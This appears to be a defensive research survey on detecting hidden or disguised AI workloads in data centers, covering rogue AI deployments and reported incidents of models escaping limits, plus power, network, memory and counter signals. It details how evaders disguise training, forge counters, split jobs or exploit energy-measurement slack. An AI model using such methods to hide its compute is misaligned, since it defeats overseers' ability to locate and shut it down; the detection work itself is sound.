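# Disguised AI workloads on cloud and data-center hardware, and how operators detect them

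## Who might hide an AI job, and who could notice

An AI workload, or job, is a computing task that trains or runs an AI model. A hidden job is undeclared or presented as something else. Examples include a training run disguised as a scientific simulation and a model running on a customer's account without the customer's knowledge. Operators, the organizations that run the hardware, can look for signs of hidden jobs in billing records, network traffic, power use and chip activity, mostly without reading anyone's code or data.

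A company might hide a job to get around a regulation. A rogue AI (an AI system acting outside the control of the people responsible for it) would have reason to hide its jobs because it can't run without hardware, and whoever controls the hardware can switch it off.

Emergency plans depend heavily on that fact. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts containment measures into three classes of severity. The mildest class is limited to a single facility, and the harshest cuts power and industrial production. The middle class, "compute infrastructure denial", shuts down particular clusters or cloud regions. Gruetzemacher notes that it works only if the AI depends on infrastructure that authorities can reach, and leaves detection to others. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, write that someone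 must first find out which physical machines the AI is running on. They consider the shutdown fairly simple so long as the AI is confined to data centers, but warn that the search "could be very difficult or effectively impossible". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the search has to finish in time, and that the interruption mustn't create a worse hazard than the one it removes.

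A poor search disrupts other customers even when the shutdown works. If the operator knows only which region the job is running in, it has to turn off everybody there instead of closing one account.

### The hardware and who shares it

Large AI models run on accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The most familiar are graphics processing units, or GPUs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines the standard terms for the surrounding infrastructure. A node is a single computer, often with several accelerators. A cluster is a group of linked nodes that can work together on one job, and a data center is the building that supplies clusters with power, cooling and network connections. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of accelerators.

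Many AI developers rent this equipment, and each renter is called a tenant. Several tenants may share a building, a node or even a single GPU, which the operator can partition among them. The host operating system keeps tenants separate, usually together with a hypervisor, a program that gives each tenant its own virtual machine. Only the operator is supposed to control this software. Other developers run their own data centers, so the operator and the user are the same company.

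### What a GPU does in training and in inference

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for using them to turn text into more text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training changes the weights, which then stay fixed during inference, when the model produces output.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides a training step into three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the chip calculates how each weight contributed to the errors. The optimizer update then adjusts the weights. Inference has no backward pass or update. The update is the easier of the two to recognize because the chip spends it mostly moving data in and out of memory instead of calculating, which causes a brief dip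 in power draw that is rare in inference. Fine-tuning, which adapts an already trained model with a smaller dataset, goes through the same three phases. A variant called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) updates only a small fraction of the parameters, so the dip is shorter and easier to miss.

The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, conclude that training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as only processing it, and they treat this ratio as a physical constraint that no disguise can remove. Because the ratio is per token, an observer who doesn't know how many tokens the chip processed can't infer it from total energy use. A GPU that answers questions all day may well use more energy than one that trains for an hour. That is one reason to look at the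 pattern of activity over time and not just the total. Gargiulo and Kulp use only measurements that ignore the signal's overall size.

Training one model on many GPUs produces a second pattern in their power use. Each GPU does its share of the calculation, then all of them stop to exchange results before the next step, so power drops during each exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts this cycle at about once a second for large runs. The rate, called the iteration cadence, varies because every step has to wait for the slowest GPU, and GPUs slow down when they overheat or their network links are congested.

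Inference on a language model has two phases. The model first reads the prompt (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). Prefill is short and heavy on calculation, and it draws relatively high power. Kimpson and colleagues model a busy server as handling many requests together and adding or dropping requests at every step, so the work has no regular rhythm. They built their inference signal from knowledge of how serving software schedules requests and did not record it in a real data center.

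### Three places a rogue AI could be

**A paying tenant.** *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "rogue replication" for when an agent copies itself, obtains computing power, evades shutdown and keeps running without authorization. The simplest way for an agent to obtain computing power is to rent it, which makes it a tenant. Rahman and Tajdari describe a tenant as controlling the programs it runs but not the host operating system, the hypervisor or the hardware.

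Operators monitor their machines mainly to bill accurately and keep the hardware healthy. Heim and colleagues examined how easily a customer could falsify the data that cloud providers already collect. Names, addresses and payment details can be forged. Records of which hardware the customer rented, and for how long, are nearly impossible to alter. Power and network patterns fall in between, because a customer can change them by changing the job, though this would probably slow it down. The provider can close an account at will, but it can't pick out and stop one particular model because it doesn't look at code or data.

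Heim and colleagues want providers to concentrate on the few customers with enough hardware to train a frontier model and to ignore the vast majority of jobs. That makes sense for regulating large training runs, but it could miss a rogue AI, which might need only a few nodes just to keep running. Barnett and colleagues would catch such an AI earlier, with strict identity checks or proof that the customer is human.

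An AI **intruder** using a stolen account can do whatever the account holder could. It passes the identity check because the account belongs to a real customer. In this case, though, the account holder could also notice, because they know what they ordered and receive the bill. People who secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines are in much the same position.

An AI that breaks into the machines themselves is harder to classify because its control depends on whether it reaches only one user's programs or also the host operating system underneath. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one such break-in, in which OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An intruding AI could also run on personal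 computers outside any data center, where there may be no operator watching.

**A system inside its own developer's cluster.** METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to internal models and unpublished information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It judged that the companies' internal agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments during that period, but could not have made them highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected that robustness to grow substantially within months, so the second judgment is less likely to still hold.

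Control in this position starts with the permissions the developer has granted, which can be broad. Developers increasingly use their models to automate their own research, so agents routinely start jobs on the cluster. A hidden job there might have a valid owner and a believable name. There is also no separate provider checking identities and sending invoices. Oversight comes from the developer's own systems for monitoring agents and, recently, from some outsiders. Charnock and colleagues describe how one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, but they could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

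### Three questions that get confused

Accelerators also run graphics, physical simulation and cryptocurrency mining. When a tenant claims to be forecasting the weather, an operator has to determine whether the job is AI at all. Heim and colleagues think the job's observable properties will usually show whether it is.

Most research has focused on telling training from inference, because regulators have cared about training above a certain size. For instance, a US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector first classifies a job as AI or non-AI, then classifies AI jobs as training or inference.

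*Is it authorized?* Knowing that a job is AI, and whether it is training or inference, doesn't settle this. Many tenants are authorized to train models. If a rogue model generates text on a cluster meant for generating text, a detector that correctly labels the job as AI inference has found nothing unusual. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) also separates these problems, placing the classification of a job in its assessment category and the checking of a claim about a job in its verification category.

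*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes the method that comes closest to testing for authorization. The operator declares what work a GPU will do, and the inspector records the electrical current of that work, then flags any later departure from the recordings. This signature check needs no examples of forbidden work, which is an advantage when nobody knows what a rogue AI would run. But it only compares a signal with a declaration. It can't establish permission, which depends on people and accounts, because two jobs with different owners can draw the same current.

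### From suspected operators to rogue AIs

Most detection experiments model a cheating company rather than a rogue AI. The company controls its own chips and has agreed not to train on them but does so anyway, while an outside inspector tries to catch it. Gargiulo and Kulp, Kimpson, and Kimpson and colleagues all use this setup because they are writing for people who may one day have to enforce an agreement on AI. Rahman and Tajdari also consider a cheating tenant.

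The suspected operator is a strong opponent. Kimpson and colleagues let it choose the jobs, their timing, what else shares the building and even the equipment that delivers the power, and they assume it knows exactly how the detector works. The one thing it can't touch is the inspector's meter. A rogue AI's powers depend on where it is:

| What the hider controls | Suspected operator | Rogue tenant or account thief | AI that runs the operator's management software |
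|---|---|---|---|
| Code and timing of its own job | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software that reads the GPU's built-in counters | Yes | Normally no | Yes |
| What else runs on the cluster | Yes | No | Yes |
| Power supply, batteries, wiring | Yes | No | Only what software can reach |
| A probe or meter that someone else owns | No | No | No, if it is truly separate |

For a rogue tenant, most of this is good news. It has fewer ways to disguise a job than the operators in the experiments, and Rahman and Tajdari expect disguises designed for one setting to transfer reasonably well to the other, because the energy constraint applies in both. The GPU's built-in counters also become more believable. Against a dishonest operator, Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if special hardware stops the operator from forging the readings. Against a tenant, the operator's own control of the host does that job.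 (The exception is a tenant who rents a bare machine and installs the operating system. That tenant may control the counters' software too.)

A small job is easier to hide. In the simulated data center that Kimpson and colleagues use, one dominant job takes 90% of the peak power, and the background includes four small training runs at 1.25% each. Those small runs are present whether or not the operator is cheating, and the alarm threshold allows for them. A rogue tenant's small job would look like one of the four, so high detection rates for the dominant job don't show that the method would find it.

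An AI that has taken over the management software is much more like the suspected operator. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. Similarly, Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the software could replay old, innocent readings while something else runs, and that a better classifier wouldn't help. Results that depend on built-in counters therefore apply to this case only if the hardware protects the counters, while results from external probes and meters mostly still apply.

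The experiments treat the whole company as the adversary, whereas here the software is compromised but the staff presumably are not. This is a large advantage for the defenders, because staff can clamp a probe on a cable or unplug a rack themselves. The probe has to be independent of the AI, however. If it sends its readings to a server that the AI administers, the AI can forge those too.

An evader may also be able to get the detector itself. In the last round of their tests, Rahman and Tajdari gave the evader the inner workings of their classifier. They call this a disaster scenario and compare it to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the detector. An AI inside the company that built the detector might need only read access to a code repository. The last round produced the lowest detection rates in the study, even after the classifier had been retrained on other disguises,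 and those are the figures to plan around for an AI in this position.

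## Choosing what to measure

The more closely an operator monitors a machine, the more it learns about both the job and the customer's business. Billing records are the least intrusive source and the job's code is the most intrusive, with power, network traffic, chip activity and memory use in between.

Someone hiding a job can either forge a reading or change the job so that an accurate reading misleads. Forging doesn't slow the job down, but a tenant can normally only change the job.

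The table below is ordered from least to most intrusive. It builds on a similar list that Heim and colleagues compiled from privacy policies, public documents and interviews with six commercial providers.

| Measurement | What differs between jobs | Who already collects it | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware rented and hours used | Large training runs need many linked accelerators for weeks. Small jobs of every kind look alike. | All providers, for billing | Whoever controls the provider's own systems |
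| Power | Training dips at updates and exchanges. Inference follows incoming requests. Non-AI work varies by program. | Providers, for maintenance | A tenant, by changing the job. Whoever controls the host can also forge software readings. |
| Traffic between servers | Training makes large, regular exchanges. Separate inference groups exchange little. Some simulations also exchange data regularly. | Providers, for maintenance | A tenant, by changing the job or adding dummy traffic. Whoever controls the switches can forge the counts. |
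| Traffic within a server | Often heavy in both training and inference. Mining needs little. | Some providers | As for traffic between servers, except that the host supplies the counts |
| Accelerator utilization | Usually steady in training and variable in inference. Low-precision arithmetic sets AI apart from most scientific work. | Some providers, with difficulty on bare machines | A tenant, by pacing the job. Whoever controls the host can forge the counters. |
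| Memory use and memory traffic | Training stores extra data for every weight and rewrites the weights. Inference leaves them unchanged. | Some providers record the amount used. Nobody yet records changes to weights. | A tenant, by reserving memory it doesn't need. Whoever controls the host can forge the counters. |
| Code and data | They show directly what the program does. | Normally only the tenant | Anyone who can show one program and run another |

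### Billing records and hardware

Heim and colleagues turn rental records into a compute budget by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the hours rented and an assumed level of use. The budget is an upper limit on any single job, so it can rule some jobs out. For example, an H100, one of NVIDIA's data-center GPUs, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a server with eight of them can perform about 2 × 10²² in a month. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need roughly 5,000 times that amount.

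The same server could fine-tune a model, run a chatbot or simulate a protein, and the invoice would be identical. Billing records are good for finding customers who could be running huge training jobs, but they are nearly useless for determining what kind of work a small job is doing.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more pessimistic even about large jobs, because a state hiding its own training could divide one large job into many that look unrelated.

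Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster. Heim and colleagues suggest using these measurements to check whether machines elsewhere are taking part in a job. They expect a large training run to exchange little data with the internet, whereas a model serving customers constantly receives prompts and returns answers. But a rogue AI might run inference without serving customers, so low internet traffic doesn't rule out inference.

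### Power

An operator can read power from a sensor on the GPU, at the server's power supply or at the building's meter. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider power readings difficult to falsify without physically modifying the equipment. That is true of a separate meter but not of the GPU's own sensor.

High power shows that a chip is busy, but power doesn't rise in proportion to the amount of calculation. Patterns over time could also identify a job, and Scher and Thiergart point to moments when many GPUs start or stop together. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B language model, such moments made the data center's power fluctuate by tens of megawatts. A small job causes much smaller swings, so the farther a meter is from the chip, the less useful it is for finding small jobs.

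Heim and colleagues think that disguising a job's power use would make it substantially less efficient. Scher and Thiergart think a disguise might make training about 20% less efficient. These estimates differ less than they seem to, because a loss that matters to a company may be trivial to a government. Later measurements suggest that 20% is too low, at least on a single GPU. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%, and a detector trained on three of the disguises still caught most of the runs that used the fourth. However, they tried only four disguises, and someone may find one that slows training less.

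Power is a much weaker clue for anyone outside the site. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, so a load of that size doesn't identify an AI facility. Smaller loads could also belong to hospitals, hotels or cold-storage warehouses. A site that generates its own electricity might not show up in the utility's records.

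### Traffic between servers

The usual way to spread training over many servers is to give each group of GPUs a copy of the model and a different batch of text. After each batch, the groups combine their gradients (the calculated adjustments to the weights) so the copies stay identical. A model with 70 billion weights has 70 billion gradients, so at 2 bytes each, every copy has about 140 GB to combine with the others each time.

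Copies of a model that answer different users have nothing to combine. Each receives prompts and returns text at a few bytes per token, so even a long answer is a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising differences between training and inference. They estimate that efficient inference needs dozens to the low hundreds of closely linked GPUs, while large-scale training links thousands. They also propose limiting network capacity between small groups of GPUs so that inference can continue but large training runs can't. They argue from how the algorithms work, not from traffic measured in a working data center.

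The difference applies only between separate inference groups, and one group may cover several servers. A very large model doesn't fit in a single server, so the servers holding its parts exchange intermediate results for every token. Some serving systems also run prefill and decode on different machines and send each conversation's stored state from one to the other. An operator that sees heavy traffic between two servers needs to know whether they belong to the same group before drawing any conclusion from it.

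*Beyond Training* (2026) warns that training algorithms designed to communicate rarely can make each machine's compute and bandwidth "indistinguishable from non-AI workloads". This is more plausible for bandwidth than for compute. Between exchanges, each machine still performs forward passes, backward passes and optimizer updates, which should affect its power and memory readings as usual.

Regular data exchanges between machines don't prove that a job is AI, either. A weather simulation, for instance, divides the atmosphere among many machines, and neighboring machines must exchange data at every time step. A tenant passing off training as a simulation would have an innocent explanation for the regular exchanges.

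These exchanges take place on the data center's internal network, and *How to Catch a GPU* notes that they are not visible from outside. The operator can count the bytes crossing its own switches without reading them, which is far less intrusive than copying the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a tap on the frontend network, which carries customers' requests and the model's answers. It adds that taps on the backend network, which links the servers to each other, could directly capture the numbers used in the computation.

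*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares taps with analog sensors such as power meters. An inspector could add some versions of either to existing hardware, but the strongest taps require redesigned hardware next to the chip. Taps would let the inspector check intercepted data against the declared job. Sensors reveal much less. They help estimate how much computation took place, but the inspector would probably need a separate trusted cluster to check whether the declared work accounts for it.

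### Traffic inside one server

GPUs in the same server exchange data over fast direct links, which NVIDIA calls NVLink, and connect to the rest of the machine over a slower link called PCIe. Training and inference both commonly divide a model among the GPUs of one server, so both can produce heavy traffic between them. Scher and Thiergart therefore doubt that the volume of this traffic can distinguish training from inference. Heim and colleagues are more hopeful because different kinds of work produce different traffic patterns.

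The direction of traffic may be more informative than the amount. If each GPU holds a few successive layers of a model, inference passes results forward from one GPU to the next, while training also passes gradients back. Scher and Thiergart suggest equipment that allows data to flow only forward, but they think it would probably need a custom design and are unsure how easily someone could get around it.

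Rahman and Tajdari tested disguised training on servers with up to eight GPUs and found it harder to hide than training on a single GPU. They attribute this partly to their classifier recognizing NVLink traffic. But none of the nine counters they recorded measures NVLink, and their two traffic counters cover only PCIe. The classifier may have picked up the effects of GPU communication on other readings, such as power. Their results support monitoring all the GPUs in a server but don't show how much NVLink measurements would add.

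### Accelerator utilization

The word "utilization" covers several measurements. NVIDIA's management library, NVML, reports the share of time in which a GPU was running any program, but this can reach 100% while much of the chip sits idle. A more informative figure compares the number of calculations a GPU performs with the maximum it could perform. Developers often publish a third figure, which counts only the calculations their model strictly needs. Scher and Thiergart point out that this figure depends on the number of tokens processed, which an outside observer normally doesn't know.

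Steady chip use is an imperfect sign of training. Heim and colleagues expect training to keep a chip steadily busy and inference to vary with demand, but a long queue of requests can also keep a server steadily busy, and someone disguising training can add pauses to it. Rahman and Tajdari began their tests with disguises of this kind, and the most effective one had a 94% success rate against a classifier trained only on ordinary jobs.

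More detailed performance counters record which types of calculation the chip performs. AI jobs often use low-precision numbers, which take less memory and are faster to process, whereas most scientific programs need higher precision. This difference helps distinguish AI from scientific computing and possibly from games. Scher and Thiergart don't expect it to distinguish training from inference, because developers have also trained large models at low precision.

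Collecting detailed counters can also slow jobs too much for constant use. Rahman and Tajdari cite an earlier monitoring system, WAVE, whose profiling software made jobs take 13 to 54 times as long. Their own nine readings had no measurable effect on speed. They cover utilization, memory use, memory activity, power, temperature, two clock speeds and PCIe traffic in each direction.

An inspector who doesn't trust any counter can test the GPU directly. Monfared and colleagues propose giving it a new random problem, checking the answer and timing the reply. Hash puzzles load many of the chip's processors at once, while large matrix multiplications load the tensor cores, which perform most AI calculations. A third test makes the GPU do a series of steps in order, and a fourth checks whether data is in the GPU's own memory. A slow reply suggests that something else is using the chip, but the inspector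 can't tell from this whether the other work is training, inference or a video game. The tests also take up power and computing time.

### Memory

Training normally needs far more memory than inference. For example, the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters occupy 140 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, which two 80 GB H100s can hold. A common training method uses 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that determine the next adjustment. The total is 1,120 GB, which would fill fourteen H100s and leave no room for the intermediate results of the forward pass.

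Inference can use as much memory as training, so an operator can't rely on this eightfold difference to recognize training. While generating text, a language model stores intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. This store, called the key-value cache, takes about 0.33 MB per token in a model designed like Meta's Llama 3 70B. A hundred conversations of 30,000 tokens each need nearly 1 TB. Adding the weights brings the total to about 1.1 TB, the same as in the training example.

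Software can also reserve memory before using it. Inference programs often claim most of a GPU's memory at startup and divide it among requests later, and the memory counter includes the whole reservation. A tenant can raise any other job's reading the same way, with almost no slowdown. Rahman and Tajdari partly dealt with this by also measuring how memory use changes in the first 30 seconds and how soon it levels off.

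Adapter fine-tuning, such as LoRA, shrinks the difference in memory use between training and inference by reducing what training needs. The original 140 GB of weights stay fixed, and only a small set of added weights needs the full training state. If the adapter has 700 million parameters, 1% of the model's size, its training state takes about 11 GB. The total is about 151 GB, which is normal for an inference server, even with some extra space for intermediate results.

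Dividing the training state among GPUs, known as sharding, can make training use less memory per GPU than inference. The 1,120 GB of training state comes to 17.5 GB per GPU when spread over 64 GPUs, while two GPUs running inference on the same model each hold 70 GB of weights. To compare the jobs correctly, the operator has to add up the memory of every GPU in each job, and it may not know which GPUs to include if the tenant is using several accounts.

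A low GPU memory total is therefore more useful than a high one. Almost any kind of job could use 1.1 TB, but a job using 200 GB across all its GPUs can't be training a 70-billion-parameter model in the usual way. It could still be training an adapter, using a method that needs less memory, or keeping some of the data in the server's ordinary memory.

Memory traffic could in theory distinguish training from inference more clearly. Training repeatedly writes new values to the memory that holds the weights, while inference only reads from it. Heim and colleagues think this is hard to avoid without making training much slower, but they write that nobody can currently measure it. NVML's memory-activity counter doesn't help, because it combines reads and writes. An operator would also have to know where the weights are, since inference constantly writes to its cache elsewhere in memory. Scher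 and Thiergart estimate that a method could be ready within three years, though they aren't sure how it would work.

### Code and data

Reading the program would usually show whether a job is training, inference or something else. According to Heim and colleagues, cloud providers read a customer's program without permission only when the law compels them or when the cluster's health requires it. Code and weights are also among an AI company's most valuable secrets.

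Even an inspector with permission to read the code has to check that the code they are shown is the code running on the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking snapshots of the GPU's memory, which could help confirm what kind of model it holds. They also consider recording the instructions sent to the GPU, though this works only if the inspector trusts the GPU to carry them out. A developer whose own cluster might contain a rogue AI is better placed than a cloud provider because it already has the right to read the code, but it must use tools that the AI can't alter.

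### Early ratings and later tests

Heim and colleagues rated how easily a cloud customer could disguise each signal. Scher and Thiergart rated how feasible it would be to detect training with each signal, assuming the adversary was a determined state rather than a cloud customer. The last column below marks the signals that Rahman and Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp, or Kimpson and colleagues later tested in experiments against disguised training.

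| Signal | Heim and colleagues: ease of disguise | Scher and Thiergart: feasibility and weakness | Tested since? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware rented and hours used | Very difficult or impossible | Low, because the hider can split the job (they rate only the number of accelerators) | No |
| Power | Possible at substantial cost | Medium, because a disguise might cost only about 20% | Yes, on real GPUs and in a simulated data center |
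| Traffic between servers | Possible, perhaps at substantial cost | High as a basis for capacity limits, though new training methods may defeat them | No |
| Traffic within a server | Possible, perhaps at substantial cost | Medium, because both kinds of job use it heavily | PCIe only |
| Accelerator utilization | Possible, perhaps at substantial cost | Medium, because a disguise might cost only about 20% | Yes, together with other counters |
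| Numerical precision | Possible, perhaps at moderate cost | Low, because training and inference can use the same precision | No |
| Changes to weights in memory | Difficult | Medium, with uncertain reliability | No |

Power has by far the most experimental support. These experiments offer no support for traffic between servers, which Scher and Thiergart rate highest, so an operator relying on it would first have to test it on its own network. Rahman and Tajdari's results are for a combination of readings, so they don't show that utilization or memory use alone would be enough.

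### What confidential computing hides

Confidential computing keeps a tenant's code and data unreadable to the operator. The hypervisor normally has full access to the server's memory and the GPU's. Confidential mode blocks it from reading either and leaves it only a limited set of controls for managing the GPU, according to ACM Queue. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists training data, prompts and model weights among the protected material, and says the feature is available on the Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Rubin platforms.

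The operator also loses some measurements. On the H100, NVIDIA disables all performance counters in full confidential mode because an attacker could use them to infer secrets. The company's guide to secure AI operations adds that firewalls block developer tools such as Nsight Systems, which traces what a GPU is doing. As a result, the operator cannot monitor numerical precision in detail, for example.

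Confidential mode doesn't necessarily block simpler readings such as power and temperature, which come from routine sensors rather than performance counters. But if they are available only inside the tenant's virtual machine, the tenant may be able to alter them. Before relying on any GPU counter, an operator should check that its own host can still read it with confidential mode on.

Whether traffic between GPUs can be encrypted depends on the hardware generation. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, Hopper's multi-GPU mode doesn't encrypt NVLink traffic, while Blackwell has dedicated hardware that encrypts it at nearly full speed. A user later confirmed that this works on a server with eight Blackwell GPUs. Encryption hides the contents of messages, but an observer on the network between servers can still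 see roughly how much data is moving and when, unless the sender adds dummy traffic.

Billing records and external power meters should still work in confidential mode, since neither needs access to the protected memory. This mode can also make power readings easier to interpret. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its cluster-management software state that a virtual machine using several GPUs in this mode must receive all the GPUs on that server. The operator can then attribute all of the server's GPU power to one tenant.

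The operator also controls whether the feature is available, because the host issues the commands that turn it on and off. The operator could therefore reserve it for customers whose identity it has checked thoroughly. But it can't secretly turn the counters back on for a suspicious tenant, because the developer mode that restores them appears in the attestation report, a signed description of the machine's configuration that the tenant can inspect.

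Attestation can also help the operator. Petrie and Aarne describe using signed records to prove which software and data a tenant loaded, so that an auditor with complete logs could confirm what the job was. A rogue tenant has no reason to volunteer these records, so a provider would have to require them from any tenant using confidential mode.

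## What a disguise can change and what it costs

Every disguise changes only some of an operator's readings. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) distinguishes splitting a job into smaller pieces from masking what kind of job it is. The table below uses five classes, because masking covers several different techniques and forging the readings is separate from both splitting and masking. An evader can combine them.

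| Disguise | What it changes | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating another kind of job | Patterns in power, utilization, memory use and traffic | The computation the hidden job needs, and the hardware on the bill |
| Mixing hidden work with permitted work | Averages of power and utilization over time | Each optimizer update, which a fast enough sensor can still pick up |
| Slowing or reshaping the work | Average power, utilization and the iteration cadence | The number of calculations per token. Rental hours go up. |
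| Splitting the job | The size of each account's bill and each site's power use | The total across all the parts |
| Falsifying the readings | Built-in counters, logs and reference recordings | Power at a meter the evader can't reach |

Seferis and Fist argue that masking can only add activity. A tenant can add fake work to a training run, but the run still needs the same computation, speed and bandwidth, so it will still cross any threshold set for these. They are right about computation but not about speed, because a tenant who is willing to wait can run the job more slowly. They propose setting the speed threshold so low that a frontier model would take years to train below it, but small jobs could still stay under it. They also suggest treating any job above 10²⁴ operations as possible training. A server with eight H100s would need about four years at peak speed to reach that total.

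Fake activity can leave traces. Rahman and Tajdari measured a desktop computer's power use at the wall socket and compared it with the GPU's own power reading. During ordinary AI and scientific jobs, the rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts. Four kinds of disguise raised that to 180 to 230 watts by keeping the main processor busy, an increase the GPU's counters did not show.

Mixing workloads hides training by making the evidence of it rare. When Gargiulo and Kulp mixed adapter training with inference, the optimizer update took up only about 1% of each five-second recording. An update that short barely changes an average over the recording, but a detector that looks for brief events could still find it.

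An evader can falsify the recordings a signature check relies on before the hidden job runs. Kimpson found that training a model while the inspector records the permitted work can cause the check to accept training. The check then misses the hidden job and raises no alarms on permitted work, so nothing looks wrong. Operators who use this check should make the recordings on machines that no suspect can reach, then test the check on known training jobs.

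### The energy argument

Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics favors the detector because training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference. For each token, a model with N weights performs about 2N operations in the forward pass, one multiplication and one addition per weight. The backward pass takes about 4N because it calculates both how to change each weight and how much error to pass back to the previous layer. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, compared with 2N for inference.

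The ratio is smaller for adapter training, which can skip most of the calculation of how to change the original weights. That leaves roughly 4N operations per token, twice as many as inference.

A bigger problem is that the comparison assumes equal numbers of tokens. Suppose a server normally runs inference on 10,000 tokens a second, or 864 million a day. Training the same model on 864 million tokens would take three times the usual computation, and the operator might well notice. But if the tenant trains on only 288 million tokens, the day's total computation is what the operator expects.

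The tenant could also keep serving most of its users. If it cuts inference to 90% of the usual amount, the other 10% of the computation is enough to train on 28.8 million tokens a day. In general, when a server's usual load is L tokens of inference and it actually processes I tokens of inference, it can train on

T = (L − I) / 3

tokens without changing the total. The factor of three makes hidden training more expensive but never brings T to zero.

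The energy constraint limits how much training someone can hide, but 28.8 million tokens a day is enough for small fine-tuning jobs. A dataset of 10,000 examples with 500 tokens each has 5 million tokens, so one pass over it would take a little over four hours. At the same rate, pretraining on 15 trillion tokens, about what Meta used for Llama 3, would take more than 1,400 years.

### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

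Even that limit assumes the operator can work out the number of operations from the energy used. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this on NVIDIA A100 GPUs and found that the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly because of the number format. With the format fixed at 16 bits, it still ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mostly because of the values the chip was multiplying. Multiplying zeros took the least energy.

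This gives an evader room to cheat. It can do its declared work on cheap values, leave the inspector to allow for expensive ones, and spend the difference on hidden work. The inspector is also unsure how much power the chip uses for things other than calculation. Kimpson and colleagues combine the two uncertainties into an upper limit:

hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) / lowest energy per hidden operation

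The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. More declared work provides more cover but less free time, so the evader does best somewhere in the middle. On the A100 the worst case came when declared work filled 42% of the machine's capacity. The hidden work could then be as much as 1.16 times everything the machine could do in the declared number format. (It can exceed 1 because the A100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones.)

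The 1.16 figure is deliberately pessimistic because it was calculated with every unknown set to the value that most helps the evader. To test what an evader could achieve in practice, Kimpson and colleagues built pairs of runs with equal energy use, one honest and one cheating. The cheating runs still hid a lot of computation undetected, up to 0.41 of the machine's capacity.

An inspector with more information can lower the limit. Rerunning the declared work on trusted hardware shows how much energy it should have used, which lowers the limit from 1.16 to 0.34. Multiplying zeros is useless to an evader, so the inspector may also assume that the hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as the real language-model calculations in the study. The limit then falls to 0.071, and a tighter estimate of overhead lowers it to 0.059.

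However, nobody can reach 0.059 today. Rerunning the work helps only if the inspector knows the original chip's clock speed, because faster settings use higher voltages and more energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues know of no deployable way to observe that speed independently, and without one the limit stays at about 1.

For a rogue AI, 0.059 of an A100's capacity is a substantial amount of computing. The GPU can perform up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so that fraction is about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a day. A model with 3 billion weights could use them to process about 265 million tokens.

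These numbers come from one type of chip and its built-in energy counter. An external meter would also measure the energy used by cooling and power conversion, which adds uncertainty. A cloud provider is in an even weaker position because its tenants don't normally declare how many operations they will perform. But the calculation uses only total energy and ignores how power changes from moment to moment, so detectors that look for optimizer updates or a regular cadence can find workloads that the total doesn't reveal.

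### Four kinds of cost

**Lost throughput** is the easiest penalty to measure, in training tokens per second. The worst of Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises reduced throughput by up to 69%, which makes a run take more than three times as long. Studies report this slowdown in different ways. In their work on building power, Kimpson and colleagues give the extra time per token, which would be about 225% for the same loss.

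**Poorer learning** doesn't show up in tokens per second. One disguise in the building-power study varies how much data goes into each optimizer update, which makes the iteration cadence less regular. The GPU stays busy, but the model learns less from each token. In tests on a model with 30 million weights, the disguised runs needed 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result as an undisguised run.

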